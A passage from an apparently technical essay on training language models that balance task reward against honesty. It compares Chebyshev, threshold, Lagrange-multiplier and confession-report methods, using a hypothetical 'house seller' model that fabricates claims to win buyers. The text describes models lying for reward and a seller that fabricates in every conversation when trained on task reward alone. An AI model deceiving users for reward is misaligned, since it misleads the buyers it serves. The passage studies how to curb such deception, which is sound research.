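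The count understates how well Pareto Q-learning did. The one treasure it missed is worth 24 and takes 13 moves to reach. Shah and Jeewa discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, which reduces this treasure's value to 6.78 and its time penalty to 7.46. The treasure worth 16, nine moves away, has a discounted value of 6.89 and a time penalty of 6.13. It is worth more and takes less time, so the missed treasure isn't on the discounted front.

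Chebyshev's poor result is consistent with the geometry, because the formula scores a whole trip, but the learner applied it separately at each move, to its estimates of the treasure and time still to come. So a submarine that has already spent ten moves chooses as if the trip were just beginning. Shah and Jeewa note that the method isn't guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal policy, and they saw it find some solutions during training and then lose them.

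In a second grid, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes, the ranking reversed. The weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.4, against 49.0 for Chebyshev. It found 12 solutions to Chebyshev's 9 according to the paper's table, but 14 to 11 according to its text. Nobody knows the true front of this problem. The weighted sum may have won because the front is mostly convex or because the Chebyshev learner trained badly, and we can't tell which from this experiment. Pareto Q-learning could not run here because its tables would have been too large. A language model would need far larger tables, because every partial text is a state.

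### Smoothing the maximum

Neural networks learn from gradients, which give the direction of steepest improvement, and the maximum makes the gradient abrupt. While the house seller fabricates in less than a third of conversations, the shortfall in task reward is larger and training pushes only for more visits. Just above a third, it pushes only for less deception. Smooth Chebyshev scalarization blends the two:

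C_μ = μ·log( exp(w(R* − R)/μ) + exp((1 − w)(D − D*)/μ) )

When μ is close to zero, this is nearly the maximum. When μ is large, it behaves like a weighted sum.

For the house seller, the gradient of C_μ points in the same direction as that of a weighted sum with the penalty weight

λ = ((1 − w)/w)·exp( ((1 − w)D − w(1 − R))/μ )

So λ now rises when the seller becomes more deceptive and falls when the seller loses buyers. At w = 0.5 and μ = 0.05, λ is 0.007 for a completely honest seller and about 22,000 for one that always fabricates. It passes the switching weight of 0.5 when the seller fabricates in 29% of conversations, and training settles at that rate.

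Too much smoothing undoes this. When w = 0.5 and μ is above 0.36, λ is over 0.5 even for an honest seller, so the best policy is H. If the developer must choose one of the three fixed policies at this w, E is the best choice only when μ is below about 0.076.

In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) gradually lower μ during training, but raise it again when the gradients of different objectives conflict. They test this mainly on a ground robot that has to find objects, limit its exposure and explore. Over eight weightings with five runs each, their method averaged a hypervolume of 0.291, compared with 0.199 for a weighted sum and 0.122 for the plain Chebyshev maximum. Versions with a fixed μ ranged from 0.125 to 0.200.

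Most of the gain seems to come from other parts of the algorithm. One of these, gradient projection, removes the part of each objective's gradient that works against another objective. Without it, hypervolume fell to 0.187, below the weighted sum. With μ fixed at 0.01, adding all the other parts raised hypervolume from 0.125 to 0.276. Across the fixed values of μ, the other parts added between 0.06 and 0.15, while changing μ within the full algorithm shifted hypervolume by less than 0.03. With the best fixed μ, the full algorithm reached 0.290, matching the adaptive version.

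The true front of the robot task is also unknown, so the higher hypervolume doesn't show that the method found policies that a weighted sum would miss. Better training of policies that some weighting already favours would also raise the hypervolume.

### Non-linear objectives in PPO

Developers often train language models with PPO, which limits how much one update can change the probability of any action. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes four attempts to use non-linear objectives with PPO, all of which failed. According to the paper, such objectives change the weights from one batch to the next, which changes the effective size of an update in ways that PPO's limit was not set to handle.

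One attempt used a log-sum-exp formula like the one above. It behaved like a weighted sum with mild settings and made training unstable with sharp ones. Another weighted each objective by the inverse of its lead over a worst-case value. Early in training, the estimates of that lead were poor, and small errors produced huge weights. The paper gives no scores for any of the four attempts, so readers can't tell how large the failures were.

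The log-sum-exp attempt was also not quite a test of Chebyshev scalarization, because it combined PPO's training losses. These measure how much the policy has improved since the last update, so they start near zero for every objective each time and don't measure how far R and D are from their ideal values.

*GraphAllocBench* also combines smooth Chebyshev with PPO, but calculates the combined score first and gives it to PPO as an ordinary reward. In its city-planning problems, this agent was the most robust of four methods on the hardest non-convex tasks, although another method had the highest hypervolume on most problems. The agent still had trouble where the front was broken into separate pieces. In one task, an objective gave no reward until the agent had produced more than five units, and the agent often wasted resources by stopping short of that.

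This suggests that PPO can work with a non-linear score if the score is given as a reward. A grader can give a language model such a reward at the end of each conversation. A formula applied to averages over many conversations is harder to use, because no single conversation determines R or D. The developer has to estimate both from recent conversations and update the weights as the estimates change.

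### Thresholds

Thresholded lexicographic ordering needs no exchange rate between honesty and task reward. It ranks the objectives by priority and treats all values beyond a threshold as equally good. If honesty comes first, with a threshold of 0.5 on the deception score, all policies that score at most 0.5 count as equally honest, and the method picks the one with the most task reward. If no policy meets the threshold, it picks the least deceptive one.

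H and E both meet a threshold of 0.5, and E brings in more buyers, so E ranks higher. Any threshold from 0.40 to just under 1 gives the same result. Dornheim compared this kind of threshold method with the weighted sum.

If the threshold applies to average deception and the seller may randomise, the best policy is a mixture. With a threshold of 0.40, it fabricates in 40% of conversations and brings in 70% of buyers. Raising the threshold increases the share of fabrications by the same amount, without a jump. If the threshold applies to every episode, E is the best policy again. In that case a threshold of about 0.7 is safer than 0.40, because it leaves room for errors in the marks of both E and L.

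With a threshold on each episode, the policy must track how much of its allowance it has used, which a language model can work out from the conversation so far. A harder problem is that the rule doesn't reward coming closer to the threshold on task reward, or being more honest once within it. Near the threshold, a small change in the deception score switches training from one objective to the other. The per-episode budget in Craftax uses a smooth step to avoid this sudden switch.

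### Caps and multipliers

A cap on average deception asks for the highest task reward among policies with D no greater than some limit c. The usual way to train with a cap is to keep the weighted sum and let the algorithm adjust λ, which is then called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(D − c))

where η is a step size. The adaptive constraint in the Craftax experiment worked on the same principle.

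The seller still trains on R − λD, though, so the best policy is L when λ is below 0.5 and H when λ is above it. Suppose the cap is 0.40 and each round finds the best policy for the current λ. While λ is below 0.5, the seller fabricates in every conversation and λ rises by 0.6η per round. When λ is above 0.5, the seller is honest and λ falls by 0.4η per round. In the long run the seller fabricates in 40% of rounds, so average deception equals the cap. But a developer who stops training and deploys the latest model gets either H or L.

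*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same difficulty in an example with three regions. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in region 1 and at least a third in region 2, and otherwise as much time as possible in region 0. From region 0 it must move to region 1 or 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to region 0. A policy that chooses between the two allowed moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each region.

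Now give the agent 1 point for each step in region 0, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2:

| Weights | Best behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| both below 1 | returns to region 0 at every chance and spends half its time there |
| λ₁ above 1 and larger than λ₂ | stays in region 1 for ever |
| λ₂ above 1 and larger than λ₁ | stays in region 2 for ever |
| both equal to 1 | anything, since every step earns 1 point |

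The first three behaviours break the requirements. With both weights at 1, all policies, including the right one, score equally well. The right policy is therefore supported, but the agent cannot learn it from any weighting.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by giving the multipliers to the policy as an extra input. During training, the algorithm draws the multipliers at random so that the policy learns the best behaviour for each set. The multipliers keep updating while the agent is in use, and its behaviour changes with them. They prove that, under mild conditions, the agent meets its requirements on average over unlimited time with probability 1. Its expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size.

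In the three-region example, the trained agent switched between never staying in region 1 and always staying there. None of the rounds shown had the required share of time in region 1, but the average over all rounds was a third. The usual method, which adjusts the policy and the multipliers together, also met the requirements on average, but it had to relearn its behaviour at each switch. In one case the policy did not change until about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier had passed the switching point.

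For the house seller, this remedy works like a random mixture, except that earlier conversations determine which policy the seller uses. The seller would fabricate for a run of buyers until the multiplier passed 0.5, then be honest until it fell back. The average would stay near the cap, but 40% of buyers would hear fabrications. A grader would also have to score live conversations, because the multiplier depends on them.

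A multiplier can settle if each λ has only one best policy. KL regularisation and the concave bonus of Lu, Herman and Yu both ensure this. With β = 0.05 and a reference model that fabricates half the time, the multiplier settles at about 0.52, where the seller fabricates in 40% of conversations. The developer can then deploy a single model that meets the cap, but it is still a mixture of H and L. To get E, the cap has to apply to each episode.

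### Weights that follow the front

Lu, Wang and colleagues' dynamic reward weighting for language models also changes the weights during training to try to reach non-convex parts of the front. As noted earlier, its gains over fixed weights seem to come from better training rather than from reaching those parts.

Showing that the method had reached a non-convex stretch would require a model that lies below the plane through three other attainable outcomes and that no other single model dominates. Continuing to train that model at several fixed weights would provide further evidence. If the model is like E, each run should move away from it to one that scores higher. Even then, a developer who judges averages and can divide users between models at random would do better with a mixture of the other three.

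Changing the weight during training also wouldn't make the run settle on such a model. For the house seller, H or L scores higher than E at every λ, so a schedule that moves λ back and forth could at best pass through E between H and L. The final model would depend on when the developer stops the run.

### A separate reward for an honest report

These methods all apply a single reward or rule to one answer that has to serve both objectives. OpenAI's December 2025 paper on confessions separates the two objectives. After its main answer, the model writes a report on how it behaved, and training rewards this report only for honesty. The report's reward does not affect the reward for the main answer.

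This removes the tradeoff from the report. Suppose a report earns h if the grader accepts it, and the grader rejects honest reports with probability f and false ones with probability q. Honest reports then earn (1 − f)h on average and false ones earn (1 − q)h, so honesty earns more whenever q is greater than f, however small h is. A penalty on the sales conversation had to exceed 0.50/(q − f) to make honesty the better policy, because lying to a buyer brings in visits. Lying in the report brings in none, so no switching weight has to be found.

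The report must have no effect on the main answer's reward. If the developer deducts λ from that reward whenever the report admits a fabrication, a fabricating seller with f = 0 earns 1.00 − λ + h by confessing and 1.00 + (1 − q)h by denying it. Confessing earns more only if qh is greater than λ. With q = 0.8 and λ = 0.6, h would have to be more than 0.75, so honesty again depends on setting a weight correctly.

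With strict separation, only the main answer's own reward determines how deceptive that answer is. A seller trained on task reward alone will fabricate in every conversation and then report that it did so. The buyer still leaves with false beliefs unless someone reads the report and corrects them. The report will also omit any falsehood that the model doesn't recognise as one.

A developer could use the reports to choose between answers, for instance by generating several and sending one whose report lists nothing worse than exaggeration. That would produce E's behaviour without any λ, but only if the seller still sometimes exaggerates mildly. After training on task reward alone, it may produce only fabrications, and the developer would have no acceptable answer to send.
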